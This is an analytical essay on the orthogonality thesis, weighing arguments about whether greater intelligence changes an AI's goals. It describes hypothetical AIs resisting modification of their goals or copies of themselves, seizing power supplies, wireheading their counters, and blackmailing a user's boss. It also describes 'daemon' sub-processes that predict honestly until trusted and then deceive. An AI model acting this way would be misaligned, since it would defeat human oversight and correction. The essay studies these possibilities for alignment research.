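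Dung also cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of metaethicists, the specialists in these questions, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. In the same survey, 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the true share lower.

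### The comparison with mathematics

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends the objection in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay is more cautious than most attacks on the thesis. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that moral realism is true at about 85% and the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true at close to 50%.

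Bentham's Bulldog argues that a machine capable of taking over the world would need to be good at reasoning in general. It would know calculus and that there can't be a married bachelor, neither of which it could learn by looking. If it can work out truths of this kind, the argument goes, it should be able to work out moral truths too. Expecting it to be good only at reasoning about means would be like expecting it to reason well about everything except black holes. Being able to imagine a genius who denies evolution is no reason to predict that a superintelligence would deny it.

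This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser settles the matter. However, the comparison between ethics and mathematics is weaker than it looks. A calculus error would make the machine's factories fail, so it has a reason to find the error, but being wrong about ethics wouldn't reduce the number of paperclips it makes, provided that it understands what humans believe about ethics.

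A comment on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* compares morality to geometry. For centuries people thought it obvious that two lines parallel to the same line must be parallel to each other. Mathematicians then found consistent geometries in which this is false. Human morality may likewise rest on assumptions, such as that happiness is good, which seem unavoidable only because all humans share them. A mind that started from different assumptions could reach different moral conclusions without making any error in reasoning.

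The strongest reply seems to be a related one from a commenter who, like Bentham's Bulldog, is a moral realist. The commenter argued that reasoning makes a set of beliefs more coherent, but a false moral view may be perfectly coherent. An agent that starts with the wrong values could therefore become more consistent without getting closer to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning also lets people grasp new and deep truths directly. If so, the objection to the orthogonality thesis is much stronger, but someone would still need to explain how a machine acquires this ability by becoming better at prediction and planning.

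Bentham's Bulldog argues from Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over milder pain on another day. On this argument, a fully rational person would see that the day makes no difference and drop the preference, and a rational machine would likewise see that pleasure is worth more than paperclips. But Parfit's man makes no factual mistake. He knows that Tuesday is an arbitrary label, that the Tuesday pain will be worse and that he will feel it. The only thing he could still learn is that the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony, and the two sides disagree about whether intelligence alone would teach him that.

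The essay also appeals to experience, quoting the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that the best German scientists of the 1930s mostly despised Nazism, with Werner Heisenberg a notable exception. This is weak evidence, since many of the leading scientists were Jews whom the regime had dismissed, and nearly all of them presumably started with ordinary human sympathies. As one commenter noted, a child who learns that theft hurts its victims may stop stealing, because the child already cares about not hurting people. A psychopath can learn the same fact and keep stealing.

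Dung discusses a more careful version of the idea from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations may depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If Railton is right, very capable systems might acquire moral abilities by default. Dung replies that a system could be able to reason about morality without wanting to be moral.

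### Müller and Cannon's two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They reconstruct the case for AI risk as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises, but only because they think each uses "intelligence" in a different sense.

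In the premise about losing control, a superintelligence is like a human mind but far better at nearly everything, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the two premises use different notions of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow. If both use the same notion, Müller and Cannon argue, at least one premise is false.

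Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. Humans can ask whether their goals are any good, and they sometimes change them. A person brought up to care only about counting sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. A machine that surpasses people at nearly everything should be able to do the same. Anyone who denies this has to claim that the machine could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them, or would not act on the revised goals. Müller and Cannon object that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

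Now suppose that both premises mean instrumental intelligence. Programs that play chess or Go at a superhuman level have plenty of it within their games, yet they are not dangerous. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider ways of winning outside the game, such as bribing its opponent or seizing the electricity supply. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine that could widen its view like the general could also reflect on goals.

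Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. People who warn about AI expect it to conclude that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why its thinking should stop short of that last conclusion.

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the risk argument. A defender could say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflection, but would then have to state and defend that view. Or the defender could say that the machine might see that its goal is wrong and lack any motivation to change. Müller and Cannon think this claim needs a defence too, and that it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary to the argument.

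### Häggström's reply

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could, and sometimes would, reflect on its terminal goals, but he denies that it would usually change them. If a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should care about preserving ecosystems instead, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Because it has not changed its goal yet, its standard is still the number of paperclips, and keeping its present goal would nearly always lead to more of them. Dung compares this to a football player who wants their team to win and so has good reason not to become someone who wants the other side to win.

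An agent may have reason to change its goal in exceptional cases, like the ones Miller and colleagues describe. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to smash a paperclip maximiser and destroy paperclips unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the more powerful AI will maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser agrees because it still judges the offer by its old goal, and accepting leads to more paperclips than refusing.

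He answers the Go example by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". The program can consider whether killing all humans is bad, but whether it concludes that killing them is bad depends on what "bad" means and whether the claim is true. A more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the program will correctly judge that killing everyone isn't bad. If it means "breaking the Ten Commandments", the program will agree that killing is bad but see no reason to care.

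This also answers the comparison with the general, who gives up a battle because she wants to win the war. Similarly, a Go program that seizes the power supply still has the goal of winning at Go. Both consider a wider range of means, but their ends stay the same. Müller and Cannon are right that a dangerous machine must consider this wider range, but they don't show that doing so would give it new ends.

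The best evidence for critics of the thesis is that humans do change their final goals. Häggström suggests that people do so partly because they don't know clearly what those goals are. Dung raises another possibility, that human final goals are more like the drives for food and oxygen, which people do not reason themselves out of. Hunger strikes weaken that comparison a little, though hunger strikers may still want the food they refuse.

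The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not recognise a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later acknowledged that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which anyone who accepts the Tall Order denies.

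### May "intelligence" exclude judgement about ends?

Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at planning, because he wants to predict what machines will do. A machine that plans superbly can change the world even if it lacks something philosophers require for full rationality. The definition is legitimate if he uses it consistently, which means that the claim that superintelligence would escape human control must hold for planning skill alone. Häggström thinks it does, because outwitting people is a matter of planning, and his argument is the stronger one on this point.

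Defining intelligence to exclude judgement about ends does not show that an agent can become a great planner without acquiring that judgement. Someone could define arithmetic to exclude algebra and still find that nobody becomes excellent at one without learning the other. Critics who think that great planning skill brings judgement about ends with it need to explain what would produce that judgement and why it would change what the agent wants. Defenders of the thesis need to explain why a real agent would have a terminal goal clear and stable enough for it to judge all alternatives by, since the paperclip maximiser example simply assumes such a goal.

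Häggström mentions a possibility, which he credits to Armstrong, that an agent's goals might shift as it reflects and eventually settle at one of a limited number of resting points, some much better for humans than others. This lies between the orthogonality thesis, under which goals could settle almost anywhere, and the Tall Order, under which all agents' goals would settle in the same place. If it is right, developers would have less freedom to choose an AI's goals than the orthogonality thesis suggests. They would need to start the AI close enough to a good resting point for its own reflection to take it there.

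## Can a mind with limited computation keep its goals separate from its beliefs?

An agent's goals might shift as it reflects and then settle at one of a few resting points. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who used to work at MIRI, offered an explanation for the shift in 2024. She thinks that in a mind with limited computation, goals and beliefs are so mixed together that improving the beliefs tends to change the goals.

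Taylor rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and what she calls the diagonality thesis, which says that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. (The image of a diagonal comes from Land, but the wording is hers.) She instead favours what she calls the obliqueness thesis, which says that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones.

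A defender of orthogonality can picture an agent as divided into beliefs, which any sufficiently intelligent agent would bring into line with the facts, and values, which thinking doesn't change. Taylor denies that real agents tend to divide this way. She expects much of a mind to fall between the two, changing with reflection but not in a way that makes all minds converge.

Taylor also takes the strong form to imply that the shortest program for an agent is about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a description of its goal. Suppose the intelligence takes a million bits and a goal takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch. If the intelligence already uses most of the concepts in the goal, adding the goal might take only 200 bits. Some goals would then add less to the length of a given mind's program than others, which Taylor counts against the strong form. This probably doesn't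 affect Yudkowsky's version, because an agent that makes paperclips for pay needs a description of a paperclip just as much as one that wants them. The difference in length matters more for predicting which agents people are likely to build.

### Coherent preferences

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the usual model of a rational agent, which combines a utility function with probabilities that the agent revises as evidence comes in. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

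An agent that breaks the conditions can lose money for nothing. Suppose it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. If it has juice, it will pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for juice. It ends up with juice again and three pence less. Philosophers call this a money pump.

No real agent can follow the model exactly. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen illustrates the difficulty with chess. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30^60 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe.

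Taylor's first argument starts from this gap between the model and real agents. Agents with little intelligence have preferences that are far from coherent, while highly intelligent agents should have nearly coherent ones, partly because incoherent preferences leave an agent open to money pumps. So it is awkward to combine low intelligence with coherent preferences, or high intelligence with incoherent ones. She adds that some values require a certain level of intelligence. For example, animals that can't do mathematics will not value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do.

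These correlations are real, but they are only limited evidence against the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom allows that simple minds can't hold complex goals. Coherence constrains only the form of preferences, so an agent that wants paperclips can be as coherent as one that wants staples.

The argument is stronger against the idea that an agent could become much more intelligent without its values changing. The agent with the drinks can escape the money pump by giving up any one of its three preferences, and its favourite drink will then be tea, coffee or juice, depending on which it gives up. It has to change its preferences, but neither its wish to avoid the pump nor its intelligence determines which one to give up. A defender of the thesis could answer that the agent had no definite terminal goal until it made the choice. That may be right, but then the thesis has little bearing on muddled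 agents, including human beings, that are becoming more intelligent.

### Trading probability for utility

Taylor's second argument is that an observer can't cleanly separate an agent's beliefs from its values. For example, suppose a planner must decide whether to build a large or small paperclip plant. The planner thinks wire is equally likely to be plentiful or scarce, and measures utility in millions of paperclips. A second planner thinks the chance of plentiful wire is 2/3, but gives every outcome in that world half as much utility as the first planner does.

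| Planner | Plant | Utility if wire is plentiful | Utility if wire is scarce | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1/2 and 1/2) | Large | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| First (1/2 and 1/2) | Small | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second (2/3 and 1/3) | Large | 6 | 2 | 4.67 |
| Second (2/3 and 1/3) | Small | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Both planners build the large plant. The second planner's expected utilities are always two-thirds of the first's, so the two would also agree about any other set of options. Taylor infers that the line between beliefs and values partly depends on how we describe the agent. Since beliefs plainly depend on intelligence, she thinks values probably do too. She considers this argument weaker than the one about coherence.

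The exchange requires the second planner's utility to depend on the world as well as on the outcome. The small plant makes 6 million paperclips whether or not wire is plentiful, yet the second planner gives this result a utility of 3 in one world and 6 in the other. Taylor writes the new utility as a function of the outcome alone, which works only if the description of the outcome includes which world it happened in. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips therefore could not be the second planner.

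*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) shows that an observer can't tell from choices alone whether an agent's utility depends on the world. Any agent that satisfies the standard axioms, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, has infinitely many descriptions in which its utility does depend on the world, and someone could even describe all such agents as having the same probabilities. But Baccelli also points out that, within each world, the exchange never changes which outcomes the agent prefers, or how the differences between them compare. The second planner still prefers 12 million paperclips to 6 million when wire is plentiful. An observer can therefore learn a good deal about what an agent wants from its choices, even though they leave its beliefs almost entirely open. This is a good reply to Taylor, because Taylor's conclusion is about values.

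Abram Demski's post *probability is real and value is complex* describes a more drastic exchange, the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. The method plots each event on a graph, with probability on one axis and probability times utility on the other. Rotating the graph, within limits, gives new probabilities and utilities that express the same preferences. In Demski's example, an agent can go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (utility 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (0.5). If the worlds are equally likely, going left is better. After a 30-degree rotation it is still better, but the agent now believes that if it goes left, it has about a 75% chance of being in Right World. Demski grants that Savage's axioms rule this out, but considers that cheating. One commenter prefers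 the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derives probabilities from conditions on beliefs before introducing utility.

The difficulty is worse for agents that make mistakes. A chess player who loses every game may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong one who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's behaviour can always be explained by more than one combination of planning method and preferences. Choosing the simplest combination does not solve the problem.

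These results all concern what an observer can infer from behaviour. Someone who read the first planner's program might still find the forecasts in one place and the paperclip counts in another. What happens when the agent learns matters more for the orthogonality thesis. Suppose both planners read a report that is four times as likely to appear if wire is going to be plentiful. The first planner's probability rises from 1/2 to 4/5 and the second's from 2/3 to 8/9. They still make the same choices as each other, and neither has changed its utilities. The exchange redescribes part of a fixed preference as a fixed bias in the agent's starting beliefs, but it gives no reason to think that learning will weaken the preference.

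Taylor also argues that Yudkowsky makes the same exchange when he imagines an alien who pays for paperclips, by replacing a desire for paperclips with a belief about what paperclips will bring. She is right that more intelligent people would revise such beliefs, for example about which aliens are honest. But someone who wants paperclips for their own sake would keep pursuing them after learning that the alien was a fraud.

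### Logical induction

The two planners have an easy task because they see at once what the report implies. Bounded agents also have to guess at the consequences of what they already know, which standard probability theory does not allow for. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply it, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a way for a reasoner with limited computation to assign sensible probabilities to such statements. Taylor, one of the paper's five authors, bases her third argument on it.

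Logical induction treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A theorem prover gradually establishes which statements are true while simple programs trade against the market. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited loss.

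Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for shares in statements of the form "digit n of π is a 7" as n grows. A trader could sell one share in each statement for 30 cents and pay out a dollar on about one share in ten. It would gain about 20 cents a share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to charge about 10 cents, unless somebody finds a quick way to calculate the digits.

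To do this, the algorithm combines more and more traders into one giant trader. On day n, it searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whatever turns out to be true. These daily limits are half a dollar, a quarter, an eighth and so on, so the giant trader can never gain more than a dollar in total.

The prices also settle down in the long run. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents for ever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. The price of an undecidable statement, which the theorem prover's axioms neither prove nor refute, settles strictly between zero and one dollar.

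Taylor takes this as evidence against diagonality, because unlimited thinking does not fix the final price of an undecidable statement. One logical inductor might settle on 30 cents and another on 70. But thinking still affects these prices. The reasoner usually can't tell in advance which statements are undecidable, and it must keep adjusting their prices to be consistent with each other. If it prices one statement at 70 cents and another at 30, and then learns that the first implies the second, it has to change at least one price. Taylor can't find a clear way to separate a part of the reasoner that follows the facts from a part that reflection doesn't change. To apply this to values, she imagines adding a symbol for utility to the reasoner's language. As the reasoner thought more, it would revise its estimates of how good outcomes are, to make them more consistent with each other and with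 general patterns.

This is her most original argument, and it seems right about agents that treat the value of an outcome as an open question, as many people do. Someone who wants to be fair may spend years working out what fairness requires, and it is hard to say whether they are learning about their goal or changing it. But a machine that defines utility as the number of paperclips could use logical induction to guess how many paperclips a factory design would yield, and revise its guesses without changing that definition.

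A commenter made the related objection that a goal becomes less tractable when the best action for achieving it depends on an undecidable statement, and that the strong form of the thesis already makes an exception for intractable goals.

Logical induction is also far from a realistic model of any mind. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently and has no way to direct them toward particular questions. It isn't a method for making decisions, and most of its good properties appear only after a very long time. Taylor reports that MIRI researchers tried and failed to reinterpret it as ordinary updating from fixed starting beliefs. Success would have made it more plausible that a designer could specify a value-like part in advance. Their failure is some evidence for her view, though such a reinterpretation may exist that nobody has found.

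She also argues that, whether or not values are separable, two agents with the same terminal goal may settle on different answers to questions that no evidence or proof can decide. Suppose both want to prevent suffering, and no test could ever show whether a digital copy of a brain suffers. If they assign different probabilities to its suffering, one might protect billions of copies that the other would delete. An AI might therefore need some human-like starting beliefs, as well as human-like goals, to act as humans would wish.

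### Sub-processes with goals of their own

Taylor's fourth argument is about what she and others call optimisation daemons. Some AI designs search through an enormous number of programs for ones that predict well. One of these programs might be an agent with its own goal. It could predict accurately until the larger system relied on it, and then give answers that served that goal. In a logical inductor, for example, a trader that had grown rich through good bets might accept a loss to push a price the way it wanted, if people were using that price to decide what to do. Taylor concludes that simple ways of dividing an agent into beliefs and values don't work, and that any successful division will look very different.

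Taylor's examples are mostly thought experiments, since nobody can run a logical inductor at a useful scale. They are a good reason to distrust neat diagrams of AI systems, but weaker evidence that goals depend on intelligence, because a daemon could have any goal. After a daemon takes over, an intelligent system still pursues whichever goal it ends up with. To threaten the strong form of the thesis, Taylor would need to show that some goals are harder to defend from daemons than others. Christiano has suggested something similar about goals that don't depend directly on sense data.

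One reader was confident that designers could build an "anti-daemon immune system", and argued that an agent that chose a design without one would do so knowingly, so something close to its original values should still prevail. The reader did not describe how such a system would work. The claim that the agent would choose knowingly also assumes that it understands its own design well enough to see the danger, and a mediocre agent that was improving itself might not.

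### Symmetries and human values

Taylor also argues that thinking reveals symmetries, where things people value differently turn out to be alike, and that people tend to adjust their values to match. For example, someone may care about surviving as the same collection of atoms. If swapping one atom for another of the same kind leaves exactly the same configuration, this preference doesn't seem to refer to anything. Other examples include the claims that people are too cautious about small bets, given how they value larger sums, and that one person's torture is preferable to a speck of dust in the eye for each of an immense number of people. She doesn't defend these claims, but observes that people who have thought more about such issues accept them more often. She expects a superintelligence to notice many more symmetries.

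Taylor's example of the preference about atoms seems to rest on a mistaken belief about the world, and even Hume would expect the preference to disappear when the belief did. The dispute about dust specks involves no such mistake, since a person can follow every step of the arithmetic and still refuse to add up tiny harms. People who like tidy theories may also be the ones who choose to think about these questions for a long time, and this might explain the correlation Taylor reports more than any effect of the thinking itself.

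Taylor's point about the human brain is more persuasive. If the brain had separate parts for beliefs and values, reflection and language should affect only the beliefs. But people change what they value partly through talking and reading, and they may describe their kindness sometimes as disguised self-interest and sometimes as an end in itself, without behaving any differently. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy human terminal goals into a machine, since humans may not have a fixed list of them. Taylor acknowledges that this does not show a superintelligence would mix beliefs and values as much as humans do. She also argues that a more intelligent agent will come to describe the world in new terms, which can leave its old goals without a clear meaning.

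### The price of flexibility

The blog post *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that someone could build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single AI could switch goals while operating. The metalworks machine has orthogonality at runtime because its scoring function is a separate part that its owner can replace.

Planning every move afresh, as that machine does, takes a lot of computation. A robot that chooses among 10 actions and looks 6 steps ahead has a million sequences to consider before every move. An agent can instead plan or practise in advance and store the results as a policy, a rule that specifies an action for each situation. Each decision is then quick, but the policy works only for the goal it was made for. A robot can use a map to find the hospital, but not a memorised route to the post office. Some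 systems learn only the facts about the world that affect their reward, so they lack the information needed for another goal. The post concludes that fully separating goals from beliefs is one extreme in a trade-off between flexibility and computation, and that neither humans nor current AI systems are at that extreme.

Theorists have calculated how much more experience an agent needs to prepare for many goals than for one in simple worlds. Suppose a world has S situations with A possible actions in each, and an agent learns from repeated attempts of H steps. According to *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent with one goal needs roughly S × A × H³ / ε² attempts to come within ε of the best possible score. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that preparing for M goals at once multiplies this number by only about log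 M. Preparing for every possible goal multiplies it by about S, and *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) proves that this increase is unavoidable. Ignoring smaller factors, an agent in a world with 1,000 situations would need about 14 times as much experience to prepare for a million goals as for one, and about 1,000 times as much to prepare for all goals.

An agent therefore needs modestly more experience to prepare for many goals than for one, but much more to prepare for all of them. The guarantee for a single goal is the same whichever goal it is, which supports the strong form of the thesis within these toy worlds. But the formulas measure experience, not computing time, and they treat every situation as a separate entry in a list, which would be unworkable in the real world.

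Commenters on *Orthogonality is expensive* objected that the thesis had always been about design. The post's author conceded that "orthogonality" was the wrong name and suggested "well factoredness". The objection is correct, because one robot can store a policy for making paperclips and another a policy for making hospital beds without either being able to switch. The post does undermine the natural assumption that a superintelligence would work equally well with any goal. If skill is tied to a goal, a finished system could lose much of its skill when its goal is changed. Another commenter suggested that foundation models, the large systems behind chatbots, have a limited kind of runtime orthogonality, because they can pursue almost any goal that a person might plausibly have.

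### Values as filters

Heylighen thinks that limited computation rules out a value-neutral intelligence. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he says that living things have many "vicarious selectors", mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. These mechanisms predict and evaluate at the same time, since the taste is both a warning of illness and a reason to stop eating. They also direct attention. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background.

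Heylighen argues that every intelligence needs filters to narrow what it considers, because the world offers far too many possibilities to examine. He imagines a paperclip maximiser trying to remove all obstacles to its plan, including hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. Replacing wood with metal would keep out the termites but bring a risk of rust. He thinks that without many independent values to tell it what is relevant, the machine would never finish planning.

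Heylighen is right that a bounded agent needs filters, but they could serve a single terminal goal. Stockfish can't search every line of play in chess either, so it estimates how promising each position is. It may rate a position higher for a safe king or an advanced pawn, but only because these are signs that it is likely to win. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to notice wire shortages and ignore most birds. Heylighen replies that rules of thumb suit particular problems and don't carry over well to others, so a single-minded machine would remain in a small niche. But making as many paperclips as possible would involve physics, trade and persuasion, so an agent with that goal would have reason to learn filters for all of them.

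Heylighen argues that a large language model gets its filters from human writing and learns human values in the process. He puts the probability that a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would propose human flesh as a raw material at zero, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. This is too confident by his own account, since he warns elsewhere in the paper that a chatbot trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. People write about blackmail often enough for it to be a plausible next step. His argument gives a reason to expect that systems trained on human text will start with broadly human habits of evaluation, but that depends on how people currently build AI and doesn't establish a limit on what an intelligent agent can want.

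### How much of the thesis survives

One reader told Taylor that none of her arguments refutes the weak form. The reader thought that an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be able to have any consistent goal that it can state in terms that fit reality closely, given the right path of learning. Taylor says that her argument about coherence puts the weak form in doubt, but she also grants that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible. The reader appears to be right, because Taylor doesn't identify a coherent, tractable goal that no highly intelligent agent could have. Her arguments do make it harder to believe that an ordinary agent could grow far more intelligent and keep exactly the goals it began with.

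Another reader doubted that this should change anyone's plans. The reader argued that if superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of those values are acceptable to humans, then influencing which ones they get is as important as ever. Taylor disagreed. She thinks people have less influence than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and that translation will alter whatever they pass on. She compares the task to steering a boat in a current, where a sensible course has to account for the current.

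The comparison is useful only if someone can say how strong the current is. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, though she admits that she doesn't know exactly what this number measures. One of her readers guessed 60 degrees.

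## Does self-improvement protect an agent's goals or change them?

Taylor expects an agent's values to shift as it becomes more intelligent. The standard counterargument is that the agent would prevent this. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that nearly every AI capable of improving itself would protect its utility function from modification. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has an instrumental reason to keep it.

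Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make 10 million paperclips in its lifetime. It could replace itself with a successor ten times as productive and choose the successor's goals.

| Choice | Expected paperclips | Expected staples |
|---|---|---|
| Stay as it is | 10 million | 0 |
| Build a successor that wants paperclips | 100 million | 0 |
| Build a successor that wants staples | 0 | 100 million |

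The agent builds the successor that wants paperclips. The third choice would look just as good to an agent that wanted staples, but this agent doesn't want staples. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* gives a human example, in which Gandhi can take a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would kill people if he took it.

Bostrom limits the argument to terminal goals, since an intelligent agent will change its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant. He also thinks that for software, keeping a goal may matter more than surviving. A program that can copy itself and move between machines has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. Omohundro's essay *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that such a program would usually still want to preserve itself, because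 it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of any other agent's.

### Judging the future by today's goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject this argument. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that instrumental rationality requires the agent to keep it. They argue that an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue any of its goals.

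In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first, and she doesn't press it. Southan and colleagues' account implies that she is never irrational, because she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second. The critic answers that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that her decision will leave it unfinished.

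Another commenter expresses the disagreement in symbols. Let V_t(s_t) be the value an agent places on the state of the world at time t, given the goals it has at that time. One kind of agent maximises E[Σ V_0(s_t)], judging the whole future by the goals it has now. This agent presses the button. Another kind maximises E[Σ V_t(s_t)], judging each moment by whatever goals it will have then. That agent would willingly start wanting a half-painted wall, and would give itself the easiest goals it could find. Southan replied that the paper doesn't predict that AIs will change their goals, only that doing so would not be instrumentally irrational.

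The critic seems right about any agent that wants the wall to be blue, rather than wanting to satisfy whatever desires it ends up having. But Southan and colleagues are right that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will preserve its goals. That also depends on whether the agent judges the future by its present goals. Developers have a practical reason to build agents that do this, because an agent that could satisfy itself by wanting less would not get much done.

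A related problem is wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own measure of success. An AI built to make paperclips might discover that it can raise the number on its internal counter instead of making paperclips. Miller and colleagues hold that the AI's goal hasn't changed, because it was always to have a high number on the counter, and that its designers misunderstood what they had built. This defends the argument for goal preservation, but it also means that an agent may preserve a goal that nobody knew it had.

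### Goals stated in outdated terms

As an agent improves itself, it also improves its model of the world, and the new model may leave out the things its goal refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of a machine that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has an obvious way to score states of the world. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and categories an agent uses to describe the world.

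An agent can avoid such a crisis if its goal concerns only its own sensory inputs, because the range of possible inputs stays the same whatever it learns about physics. AIXI, which pursues a reward signal, is an example. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and the agent might manipulate its reward signal.

He proposes translating the goal instead. For each state s in the new model, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state o in the old one. The new utility is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

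U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o).

To find a good map, de Blanc also defines a second map from the old model to the new, then tests how well the models can stand in for each other. An agent should be able to translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict what an action will do, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will see. He searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

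His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The search's answer depended on its random starting point, but the best of ten runs matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. The translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

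The same map gives a stranger result for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, it would now get full utility from the fourth of the five and about half from the middle one, although its original goal didn't make any position worth half as much as another. De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt, calls it ad hoc, and notes that it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

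Taylor argues from ontological crises against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and an agent's utility function is most naturally stated in terms of its ontology, so she concludes that its utility function will tend to change with its intelligence. Translating the utility function into a new ontology would be easy if new theories only added detail to old ones, but physics has not developed that way. She compares the change from Newton's mechanics to relativity with learning that a house has more rooms than its owner believed, connected in different ways, so that the two floor plans can't be lined up without distorting one of them. A designer could look for the translation with the least distortion, but would first have to choose how to measure distortion, which Taylor thinks is more like a preference than a matter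 of rationality. One reader thought that the lack of a good translation method so far was very weak evidence that none exists.

When an agent's model of the world changes, its old goal probably often doesn't determine how to translate that goal into the new model. This matters less for ordinary cases than for unusual ones. People did not stop wanting chairs when they learned that chairs are mostly empty space, and a machine can recognise a paperclip without treating paperclips as basic ingredients of the universe. But suppose the machine learns to build loops of wire a thousand times smaller than a normal paperclip in every dimension, each needing only a billionth of the metal. Until then, its goal did not need to specify whether such loops count as paperclips. If they do, the machine can make a billion times as many from the same steel, and it will probably make nothing else.

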